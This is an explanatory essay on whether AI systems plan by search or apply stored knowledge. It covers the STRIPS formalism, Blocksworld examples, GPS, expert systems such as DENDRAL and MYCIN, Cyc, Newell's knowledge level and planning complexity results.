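# Do capable AI systems plan from goals or apply stored knowledge?

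## Planning from a goal and using stored knowledge: what the terms mean

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and their programs reach goals in two broad ways. A program can use a description of what each action does to work out which actions would lead to the goal, or it can apply stored knowledge, such as a fact, a rule or a remembered solution. People do both. A commuter follows a route she knows, but if a bridge is closed, she has to work out a new route from how the streets connect.

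For most of the field's history, people could tell whether a program planned from a goal or applied stored knowledge by reading its code. They cannot tell this from the code of a neural network, which is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than the developers, sets those numbers by adjusting them over many examples to improve the outputs. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in a language model it produces one token. Each forward pass involves a fixed amount of computation, so a model has to write more tokens to use more computation on a hard question.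 A language model can return a correct plan without anyone, including its developers, knowing how it produced that plan.

### The parts of a planning task

The usual formalism goes back to STRIPS, a planning program of 1971. It describes the world with propositions, statements such as "block A is on block B" that are either true or false. A state is the set of propositions that hold at one moment, and whatever is missing from the set counts as false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, define an action *o* as three sets of propositions: its preconditions pre(*o*), which must hold before the action can happen; its add list add(*o*), the facts it makes true; and its delete list del(*o*), the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in a state *S*, then

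$$Result(S, o) = (S \cup add(o)) \setminus del(o)$$

and if they do not, the result is undefined. The new state is the old one plus the added facts minus the deleted ones, and everything the action does not mention stays as it was.

A planning task consists of a set of actions, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*, which is a set of propositions. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) lists the task's propositions as a fourth component, but the definition is equivalent. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from *I* to a state where every proposition in *G* is true. It is optimal if no other plan has fewer actions. The goal usually specifies only part of the final state. For example, someone who wants A on B may not care where D ends up.

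The standard example is Blocksworld, a table with some identical blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little direct practical significance but call it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. Cardiff University's *What is the Blocks World?* describes a version in which the hand has four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on top of it.

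| Action | Preconditions | Added facts | Deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty |
| put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
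| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

A domain's state space consists of all its states and the actions that lead from one to another. It is like a road map where the states are towns and the actions are one-way roads, and a plan is a route across it.

### Two routes to the same six actions

In a problem that planning researchers call Sussman's anomaly, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The problem caused trouble for early programs that dealt with one half of the goal and then the other. If a program puts A on B first, it can't move B onto C without undoing that step, and if it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both.

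Search means finding a plan by considering possible actions or subgoals and their consequences. From the initial state two actions are possible, lifting C off A or picking up B, and each leads to a new state with its own possible actions. Kvarnström (2018), in *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, describes the loop. The program keeps a list of states that it has reached but not explored, picks one, generates every state that lies one action further on, adds those to the list, and stops when a state satisfies the goal. (A search can also run backward, from the goal to what must have been true just before it.) If the program always picks the state closest to the start, which is breadth-first search, the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Here that is:

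1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

There is no shorter plan, because each block has to move at least once and each move takes two actions. No other six-action plan works.

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a system can use without search. A simple policy for Blocksworld is to unstack everything onto the table, then rebuild the goal towers from the bottom up. *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this strategy, for a simplified Blocksworld, as its example of a plan that works for every task in a domain, though it is not always a short one. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) defines a policy as solving a task if following it from the initial state always ends in a goal state, and as solving a class of tasks if it solves every task in the class.

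Applied to the three blocks, the rule moves C from A to the table, which leaves everything unstacked, then puts B on C and A on B. These are the same six actions in the same order, so a correct plan, even a perfect one, does not reveal the method behind it. The rule also appears in practice. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) read the reasoning that Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while solving Blocksworld tasks, and found that the model often took everything apart and started from scratch.

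### Ten blocks, and a table that fills up

From other starting positions, the two methods produce different plans. Suppose nine blocks already stand in the right order in a tower and the tenth, which belongs on top, lies on the table. A breadth-first search generates at most six distinct states before it finds the two-action plan of picking up the tenth block and stacking it on the tower. The stored rule first takes the tower apart, moving eight blocks to the table at two actions each (the bottom one is already there). It then stacks those eight blocks and the tenth, again at two actions each, for a total of 16 plus 18, or 34 actions.

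An answer of 34 actions would be decent evidence for the stored rule, but an answer of two is much weaker evidence for search, because a better stored rule could also produce it. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, give a rule that leaves a block alone if it and every block beneath it are already where the goal requires. The rule moves a misplaced block straight to its final place where possible, and otherwise sets one aside on the table. It also takes two actions on the ten blocks, and its plans are never more than twice the optimal length.

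Suppose the table has room for only two towers. The formal description needs only a small edit. Free places on the table become propositions, putting a block on the table requires a free place and uses it up, and picking a block up from the table frees that place again. The take-everything-apart rule now fails on its first block, because after the block is lifted off the tower, there is no free place on the table to put it down. A search over the edited description still returns the same two actions.

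Gupta and Nau's rule also handles that case, but it fails on a slightly different one. Suppose the table has room for only three towers, D is on A, B and C stand separately, and the goal is D on A and A on B. D has to come off before A can move. The rule sends D to the table, but the table is full. A search finds that D can go on C while A moves to B, and then back on A, which takes six actions and no free table space. Gupta and Nau point out that a limited table requires different planning algorithms, and they devised some. So a person had to invent a new method to replace the stored rule, while the search needed only a new description of the problem. The University of Texas at Austin's *Blocks World Planning* (2011) has students make this change to the description as an exercise and find how many steps an example takes when only four blocks, or only three, fit on the table.

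### What search costs, and how the two methods mix

This flexibility makes search slower, because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the size of the problem. Seipp (2022), in *State-Space Search*, counts the possible arrangements of blocks: 13 for three blocks, 501 for five, 58,941,091 for ten, and about 589 quadrillion for eighteen. The 13 arrangements of three blocks are six single towers, six with one block stacked on another and the third on the table, and one with all three on the table. These counts assume an empty hand. Kvarnström also includes the states in which the hand holds a block and gets 22 for three blocks.

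A search need not visit every state, as the ten-block case shows, but without guidance the number it visits tends to multiply with each additional action the plan requires. In Kvarnström's example with 400 blocks, a computer that checked 10<sup>20</sup> states a second would need 10<sup>1715</sup> seconds. Methods made for Blocksworld avoid this growth. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, report that theirs handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

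So practical searches use heuristics, which are estimates or rules that determine which options to consider first. A heuristic is usually an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel get theirs by solving an easier task that ignores the delete lists, so actions can make facts true but never false. In the three-block example, the easier task takes five actions instead of the true six, because the hand always counts as empty and C doesn't have to be put down.

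The estimate can also rank the wrong action first. It gives four remaining actions after picking up B and five after lifting C off A, although lifting C is the only right start. A search can recover if lifting C is still on its list of options, but a system that acted on the estimate alone would have picked up the wrong block.

Hoffmann and Nebel's program computes its estimate afresh from each description it receives. Other programs use an estimate that a person wrote, or that training produced, for one domain, so they apply stored knowledge within a search. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) takes this nearly as far as possible. It describes graph neural networks (networks that take objects and their relations as input) that learn from small tasks to score any state of a domain. The system then moves to the neighbouring state with the best score, which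 is meant to work in nearly all larger tasks too. This could be called a policy, or a search one step deep with a very good heuristic, and I doubt the choice of label matters much.

Something called a "policy" can also require a lot of search. *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning* (2018) gives a one-line policy that solves any solvable task by taking actions that reduce the distance to the goal until it reaches zero. The hard part is computing that distance, which generally requires search. The paper contrasts this with policies that track a small, fixed set of simple features, using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of objects.

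A program can also turn search results into stored knowledge, by saving a plan it found and reusing it or by learning a general rule from many solved examples. But storage can replace search only up to a point. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) proves that for planning in general, no stored plan covering every situation can be compact, fast and sure to find a solution wherever one exists. If the plan doesn't have to be compact, or doesn't have to be fast, the problem becomes trivial. Real systems therefore vary in how much of the work they do after receiving a goal, which is the useful thing to find out about each one.

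### Four tests

The simplest test is to change only the goal. A system is retargetable if it can then pursue the new goal. A system that has memorised a single sequence of actions fails, but the take-everything-apart rule passes because it builds whatever towers the goal describes. Passing therefore shows that the goal guides the system's actions within that domain, but not whether the system searches. Failing doesn't rule out search either, because a search may depend on a heuristic that suits only the old goal.

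Changing the domain is more demanding. The small table is one such change. It alters what the actions require, so a familiar method stops working. A system that still succeeds has done more than apply that method, though it may have another one stored. If it fails, it may have misread the new rule or run out of time. Another version of the test, obfuscation, replaces the meaningful names in a task with misleading words or random strings but keeps the structure. The system can no longer rely on familiar words, but it may still recognise a familiar problem. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still consistently recognised four of their eight domains, including Blocksworld, from structure alone. Its results on the four it never recognised are therefore more informative.

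Researchers can also check whether effort rises with difficulty. A search takes more work when a task has more dead ends, while a fixed rule takes about the same work per block. The tasks compared must have plans of similar length, because even a rule takes longer to write out 34 actions than two. For a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan in any domain described to it in a formal language, researchers can count the states it visits. For a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, the length of that reasoning is an obvious but poor measure of effort.

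Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on obfuscated tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, even though the renamed tasks have exactly the same state spaces as the originals. The model may be working out a solution because the new names no longer trigger recall of a known method, or it may just struggle to keep track of random strings. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that a model often produced very long reasoning for problems that should need hardly any, and sometimes still failed to solve them. The paper's explanation is that length may largely reflect approximate recall of the training examples. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) objects that length also varies with wordiness and with how tokens are sampled. It instead measures the earliest point in the reasoning at which the model can already give the correct answer, and notes that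 even this shows how hard the task is for one model, not how hard it is in itself.

The remaining method is to inspect the system's internals, which for a classical planner means reading the code. In a neural network, researchers look for traces of future states or rejected alternatives in the numbers the network computes, then alter those numbers to see whether the chosen action changes. The second step is needed because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A positive result comes closest to direct evidence of search. A negative result is weak evidence, because the network may encode its alternatives in a form that nobody thought to look for. Findings from a small network on one puzzle also may not hold for a large one.

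### Why the answer matters

A general planner is a process that can produce plans for a wide class of goals, including in unfamiliar domains. If a capable AI system contains one, its performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to its limits, because it may handle situations that its training never covered, as the search did with the small table. A system that relies on stored methods should perform best in situations like those it has already encountered and be more likely to fail when the rules change.

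A general planner may work equally well for a goal that a developer chose, a malicious user supplied, or training instilled by accident. Stored methods carry some of this risk too, since even the crude Blocksworld rule will build any tower on request. But that rule can only build towers, while a general planner has no such limit on the goals it can serve.

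## 1957–1991: general problem solvers and the turn to expert knowledge

The Logic Theorist, one of the earliest AI programs, could solve only one kind of problem. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote it to find proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) notes that all the program's methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted a single system that could model how people solve problems in many domains, rather than a separate program for every task, and in 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

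### How the General Problem Solver worked

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked up an operator (its term for an action) that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator's preconditions didn't hold yet, GPS made them a subgoal and applied the same procedure to it.

One puzzle it solved involves a monkey, a box and some bananas. In a simplified version, the monkey stands by the door, the box is at the window, and the bananas hang out of reach in the middle of the room. This version has four operators.

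| Operator | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| walk to a place | the monkey is on the floor | the monkey is at that place |
| push the box to a place | the monkey is on the floor next to the box | the monkey and the box are at that place |
| climb the box | the monkey is on the floor next to the box | the monkey is on the box |
| grab the bananas | the box is under the bananas, the monkey is on the box | the monkey holds the bananas |

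GPS also needs a "table of connections", which links each kind of difference to the operators that may reduce it. Here the table links what the monkey holds to grabbing, the box's position to pushing, and the monkey's position to walking and climbing. A ranking puts the differences in that same order of importance. GPS then proceeds like this:

1. The monkey's hands are empty and the goal requires bananas in them. The table gives grabbing.
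2. Grabbing has two preconditions, and neither holds. The box's position ranks higher than the monkey's, so GPS deals with it first. The table gives pushing.
3. Pushing requires the monkey to be next to the box. The table gives walking and climbing, but only walking gets the monkey to the window, and its precondition holds. The monkey walks to the window.
4. The monkey can now push the box under the bananas.
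5. GPS returns to the preconditions of grabbing. The monkey is still on the floor, so it climbs the box.
6. The monkey grabs the bananas.

This is search in the sense of working back from a goal through subgoals, and it tries very few actions. GPS never tries pushing the box to the door, because that would not reduce any difference it is working on.

But a person supplied much of what made the search efficient. If the ranking puts the monkey's position above the box's, GPS sends the monkey to the window and up onto the box before the box has moved. The monkey must be on the floor to push the box, but no operator gets it down, so the program is stuck. The loop was general, but the table and the ranking were specific to one domain. University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the program as an attempt at a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area once it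 had knowledge about that area.

George Ernst and Newell tested how widely the mechanism applied. Their book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven tasks. Besides the monkey problem, these include the Tower of Hanoi, getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, measuring water with two jugs, symbolic integration, a proof in first-order logic, parsing sentences and completing a series of letters. This was a wide range for one program in the 1960s, but the problems were small, and Ernst and Newell had to describe each one in a form that suited GPS. On larger problems, the number of combinations quickly overwhelmed the program.

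How a problem was described mattered as much as how a program searched for a solution. Ernst and Newell (1967) had already discussed this in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, and Newell later illustrated it with a puzzle that asks for proof that dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A program that represents the problem as ways of laying down dominoes has to search an enormous number of arrangements. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. With that description the problem needs almost no search. In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) observed that nobody had found a reasonable way to get a program to look for the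 better description on its own.

### STRIPS, Shakey and plans worth keeping

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson removed the need for the table of connections when they wrote STRIPS, the program that introduced the formalism of preconditions, add lists and delete lists. They wrote it to plan for Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute ran through a suite of rooms with doorways and large boxes between 1966 and 1972. STRIPS kept means-ends analysis but found the relevant actions itself. If the goal was to have a box in room 1, the program searched the add lists for an action that puts a box in a room, then made that action's preconditions its subgoals. To move STRIPS to a new domain, a person mainly had to describe the new actions, and no longer had to specify which action reduced which difference.

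STRIPS also limited its use of logical proof. Alan Robinson had published a proof method called resolution in 1965, and it was general enough that some researchers hoped to use it for all reasoning, including planning. But if an entire planning problem is stated in logic, a prover must establish after each action everything that has *not* changed, such as the positions of the other boxes and the doors. STRIPS used a resolution prover only to check what was true within one state. It used add and delete lists to get from one state to the next, so it didn't have to prove what had stayed the same.

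It did inherit GPS's weakness of working on one part of a goal at a time. With a good ranking, this weakness doesn't show in the monkey puzzle, but no ranking helps with Sussman's anomaly, the three-block problem whose shortest plan switches between the two halves of the goal. A program that first finishes putting A on B must then take A off, put B on C, and put A back on B, which takes ten actions instead of six. In 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH avoided this by leaving the order of its steps open until a conflict between them forced a choice.

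Meanwhile the STRIPS team had started to store plans. In 1972 Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson published *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, which describes how the program could turn a finished plan into a reusable one. Suppose STRIPS has found that Shakey should go through a door from room 1 to room 2 and push a box back through the same door. If the program replaced each occurrence of a name with a separate variable, the new plan might send the robot into one room to push a box that is in another. So the program rechecked why each step had worked and kept only the links that the plan depended on. The stored plan still required the box to be in the room that the robot enters, but it also covered cases where the robot pushes the box through a different door into a third room.

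STRIPS kept each generalised plan in a triangular table that recorded which conditions each step needed and which earlier step, if any, produced them. This let it use part of a stored plan as a single action in a later search. If something went wrong, the robot Shakey could also use the table to look for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still work. It could then carry on from there, repeating a step that had failed or skipping one that had become unnecessary.

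So the best-known planner of its time was reusing stored solutions within about a year of its first publication. But every saved plan adds another option for the search to consider. In the 1980s Steven Minton, working on planners of the same family at Carnegie Mellon, found that a program that saved everything could end up slower than one that had learned nothing, so it had to save plans selectively.

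### Chemistry, infections and the case for knowledge

By then many researchers had lost faith in general methods. Newell described how hopes for resolution faded within about five years, as it became clear that the method could not prove theorems that people find hard or serve other kinds of problem solving, such as robot planning. The slogan of the reaction was "uniform procedures will not work." In a later historical essay, *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Newell dated the dispute over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980 and called its consequence an "apparent paradigm shift within AI". He also warned that he was a partisan in some of this history.

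DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi developed at Stanford from 1965, did more than any other program to support the case for stored knowledge. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments that the molecule breaks into inside an instrument. A formula alone allows far too many structures, so DENDRAL first used rules about how molecules break apart to decide which groups of atoms had to be present and which could not be. It then generated the structures that satisfied those constraints, predicted a spectrum for each, and compared it with the real one.

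The group's early results for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, show how much the chemistry contributed. The formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N allows 14,715,813 structures. Rules applied to the mass spectrum cut that to 1,284,792, and adding data from nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory technique, left one. A faster general search would have helped very little, because without the rules it could not distinguish the right structure from the other fourteen million. DENDRAL did still search, using a procedure Lederberg had devised that could list every possible structure without repeats. The chemical rules determined which structures the procedure left out.

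MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, relied more heavily on its rules. It helped doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics, and its later form had about 450 rules. A typical rule says that if an organism is round, grows in chains and stains in a particular way, it is a streptococcus with a certainty of 0.7. MYCIN started from the question it had to answer, found rules that could answer it, and treated their conditions as further questions, which it settled with other rules or by asking the doctor. This resembles the way GPS works from a goal to preconditions, but MYCIN's rules were about evidence. It never worked out what a treatment would do to a patient over the following days.

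In a 1979 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers ranging from a medical student to Stanford faculty. Eight outside specialists, who did not know which recommendations came from a computer, rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best of the five by two. The study shows that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist, but the margin is too small to show that it was better. Even the highest score was only 65%, which suggests that the judges often disagreed with one another.

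MYCIN's designers had also kept its reasoning procedure separate from its medical rules. They later took the rules out and reused the procedure, under the name EMYCIN, for other subjects such as interpreting tests of lung function. GPS had the same division between a general loop and domain-specific advice, but people now expected performance to come mainly from the domain-specific part. Builders of expert systems, as these programs came to be known, therefore spent most of their time interviewing experts and writing down rules.

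### The Knowledge Principle, and what happens outside the domain

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) turned this experience into a general claim, which they called the Knowledge Principle. It holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about its domain, including facts, methods, models and rules of thumb. They accepted that a program also needs search and reasoning, but argued that without much knowledge it will soon hit a limit that no better search method can remove.

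Expert systems failed badly outside their domains. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote a 1983 complaint from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. He wrote that such systems were "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually unable to recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, he wrote, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient might well have died of dehydration before then. MYCIN's rules linked bacteria to drugs, and its designers had assumed that a doctor would deal with everything else.

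Lenat and Feigenbaum answered with a second claim, the Breadth Hypothesis. They argued that when specific knowledge runs out, an intelligent problem solver falls back on increasingly general knowledge or draws an analogy with something it knows about a distant subject. On this view, brittle programs need more and broader knowledge. This position is consistent but hard to test, because any failure of a knowledge-based program can be blamed on missing knowledge.

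McCarthy read a draft and replied in a June 1987 letter (SAILDART, 1987). He thought the paper a substantial contribution, but wrote that the need for domain-specific knowledge "has always been accepted" and that Lenat and Feigenbaum seemed to want to assert something stronger. He then asked about MYCIN, which could not plan because it did not represent events that happen over time. He wanted to know whether someone could fix this by adding rules or would have to rewrite the program from scratch. McCarthy guessed that it needed a new foundation, though its existing rules could probably be reused with little change. If he was right, a program can't gain some abilities just by adding more knowledge of the kind it already has.

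McCarthy's other example was a program with knowledge of horses and of children's birthday parties, but nothing connecting the two. Someone suggests bringing a horse to a party to give rides. Planning this means deciding whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch or do something else while each child takes a turn, and what to do about the frightened ones. Many people could plan this without ever having seen it done. The answers are in neither body of knowledge, and McCarthy argued that combining the two requires logic or something equivalent. He accepted that knowledge is important, but asked what a system does with it when no stored method fits, as when a Blocksworld program has to work with a crowded table.

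### Cyc

Lenat had already begun to act on the Breadth Hypothesis. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, aiming to build a large base of knowledge about the everyday world over the next decade. Lenat and his colleagues wanted it to contain the facts in an encyclopaedia and also what readers of an encyclopaedia are assumed to know already, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

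Lenat and colleagues also hoped that Cyc would apply knowledge from distant fields by analogy. For example, it might match medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could propose one and fill in most of the details from the correspondence. A person would then only have to check and correct the result. They expected this to solve their other big problem, the labour of entering knowledge, because the more the system held, the easier it would be to add something similar.

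An example from the Cyc builders' own account gives a sense of how much labour that took. They wanted to enter the fact that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, and found six things this could mean. The wings might be small in absolute terms, compared with those of other water birds, compared with the grebe's other body parts, and so on. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird. Cyc's language had to distinguish all six meanings, and each needed its own definition.

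Work on Cyc continued far beyond the planned decade. Lenat led it until his death in 2023, by which time Cyc contained tens of millions of rules and assertions. It found some commercial and government uses, but it did not become the system its founders had hoped for, one that knows enough to keep learning largely by itself. Having so much knowledge did not make reasoning easy either. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explained that general theorem proving was too slow over such a large knowledge base, so Cyc's engineers had written more than a thousand specialised modules to do most of the reasoning. The Breadth Hypothesis may still be right. Cyc is better evidence about how much work it takes to write broad knowledge down by hand than about what a system could do if it acquired that knowledge some other way.

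### What a system knows and how it uses it

Part of the dispute arose because researchers used the word "knowledge" for a set of rules, for the facts those rules expressed, and for what a program could do with them. In his 1980 address, Newell proposed keeping these meanings separate. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, as electrical circuits, as logic circuits and as a running program, and a programmer could ignore the circuits. Newell argued that there is another level above the program, the "knowledge level", which describes an agent only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows.

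Behaviour at this level follows a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People use this principle all the time. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to turn up, without needing to know whether she'll remember the route or work it out from a map. How an agent stores its knowledge and uses it to choose an action belongs to the level below, which Newell called the symbol level.

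Whether a system knows how to solve a problem is a question about the knowledge level, while whether it plans or recalls the solution is a question about the symbol level. The two Blocksworld programs that return the same six actions look the same at the knowledge level.

The knowledge level also leaves out how much computation a system needs to work out what to do from what it knows, which is what matters most when a problem is hard. A planner with a full description of a 400-block task has, in one sense, all the knowledge it needs to find a shortest plan, but it may never finish searching for one. Newell acknowledged this kind of gap. He called the knowledge level an approximation and said that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour it will cover.

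His own later work combined search and stored knowledge in one program. Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from 1982, acts on its stored rules as long as they settle what to do next. When they don't, which its designers called an impasse, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve it, searches for an answer, and saves the result as a new rule so that it won't need the search in a similar situation. Rosenbloom, Laird and others tried this on part of the work of R1, a successful expert system that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Even with little expert knowledge, Soar could do the task by searching. After learning from its own searches, it did the same task with hardly any search. The trained version would have looked like an ordinary expert system, but it could still search when its rules ran out.

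### What chess players remember and how far they look ahead

Both sides also pointed to human experts as evidence. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess players to think aloud while studying a position. He found that the best players chose better moves than good players did, without looking much further ahead. He also noticed that masters could reproduce a position after a glance.

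William Chase and Simon examined that memory in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner each position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly on the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. So the master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces and remembering each group as a unit, not from a better memory in general. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns.

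Simon had co-invented GPS, but his experiment with Chase became a standard argument for the view that expertise is mostly stored knowledge. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Chase and Simon studied three people, and Fernand Gobet and Simon later found, from a larger body of data, that strong players keep a small advantage even on random positions. More importantly, the experiment tested memory for positions, not choice of moves. A master who recognises a position could use that knowledge to play at once, or to search further and in better directions.

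Chess makes it hard to tell these apart, because the game is too complicated for a precise model of what a player considers. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a computer model to people's moves and used it to estimate how many moves ahead each person looked. The model scores a position by features such as three pieces in a row with an open end, and the scores determine which lines of play it explores. It sometimes leaves out a feature, to imitate human oversights. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones.

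The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe a person's search directly. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict more than moves, including how long people took and where they looked, with reasonable success. That makes it hard to argue that expertise simply replaces search with recall, at least in this game. In a memory test like Chase and Simon's, the experts also reconstructed the features of a position more accurately than novices did.

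## 1991–2023: planners that solve any formally described problem

After GPS, some researchers still wanted a program that could plan in any domain described to it. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, showed how hard that is in the worst case by proving that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

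*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives the proof in two halves. The first shows that moderate memory is enough. A task with *n* propositions has at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> actions, because a longer one would visit some state twice. To check whether one state leads to another within that many actions, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way. Each round of splitting halves the number of actions to check, so the program only has to remember about *n* states at a time. But it tries the halfway points one after another, which can take impractically long.

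The second half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander turns a computer program with limited memory into a planning task. Propositions record what each memory cell contains and which step comes next, actions carry out the steps, and the goal is for the program to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the program accepts. A method that quickly settled every planning task would therefore quickly settle every problem in PSPACE, including who can win from a given position in the game Hex on a board of any size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

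The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With a limit of one of each, the exact difficulty is still an open question. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports computer searches on small cases aimed at narrowing it down. Bylander wrote that his results, together with earlier ones, "are not encouraging for domain-independent planning."

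But a worst-case result covers all possible tasks, including ones that encode arbitrary computer programs, and few people need a planner for those. Bylander noted that a slightly modified Blocksworld belongs to an easy class, because a planner can always unstack everything and rebuild. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) show that finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete, which is also hard in the worst case, though probably less so than PSPACE-complete. If the common belief is right, the proof rules out a planner that is fast on everything, but a planner could still be fast on many domains people care about and fail on others.

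### A distance estimate from the description alone

The leading planners of the early 1990s were descended from NOAH and left the order of a plan's steps open as long as possible. They were guaranteed to find a plan if one existed, but they couldn't handle large problems. According to Geffner's *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, that changed in the middle of the decade, when Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst wrote Graphplan. Earlier planners, in Geffner's view, had searched blindly. Graphplan first worked out which facts might become true within one step, two steps and so on, and then looked for a plan. Drew McDermott, and separately Blai Bonet, Gábor Loerincs and Geffner, then used similar calculations to estimate the distance from any state to the goal.

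The estimates use an idea that Judea Pearl had examined in his book *Heuristics*. A program removes some of a problem's restrictions, solves the easier problem, and uses the length of that solution as an estimate for the original. The straight-line distance between two towns is one such estimate, because it is the length of the trip for someone who can ignore the roads. Most later planners remove the delete lists, so a fact that becomes true stays true. A program can make this change to any STRIPS description automatically.

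In the three-block example, C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The program works forward in rounds, each time applying every action whose preconditions have appeared so far and adding the results. This table leaves out actions that turn out not to matter.

| Round | Actions now possible | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A; pick up B | the hand holds C; A is clear; the hand holds B |
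| 2 | pick up A; stack B on C | the hand holds A; B is on C |
| 3 | stack A on B | A is on B |

Both parts of the goal are now present. The program then works backward and collects only the actions needed to reach them. To put A on B, the hand must hold A, which requires lifting C to clear A. To put B on C, the hand must hold B. That gives five actions, one fewer than the true plan, because the hand never has to put C down.

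Nobody could carry out this five-action plan, and Geffner calls such plans "meaningless". They are useful because they are quick to find and tend to get shorter as the real goal gets closer. The search is quick because facts only accumulate, so no action is needed twice and the number of rounds can't exceed the number of propositions. If the rounds end without producing the goal, the original task can't be solved from that state either, and the planner can discard the state.

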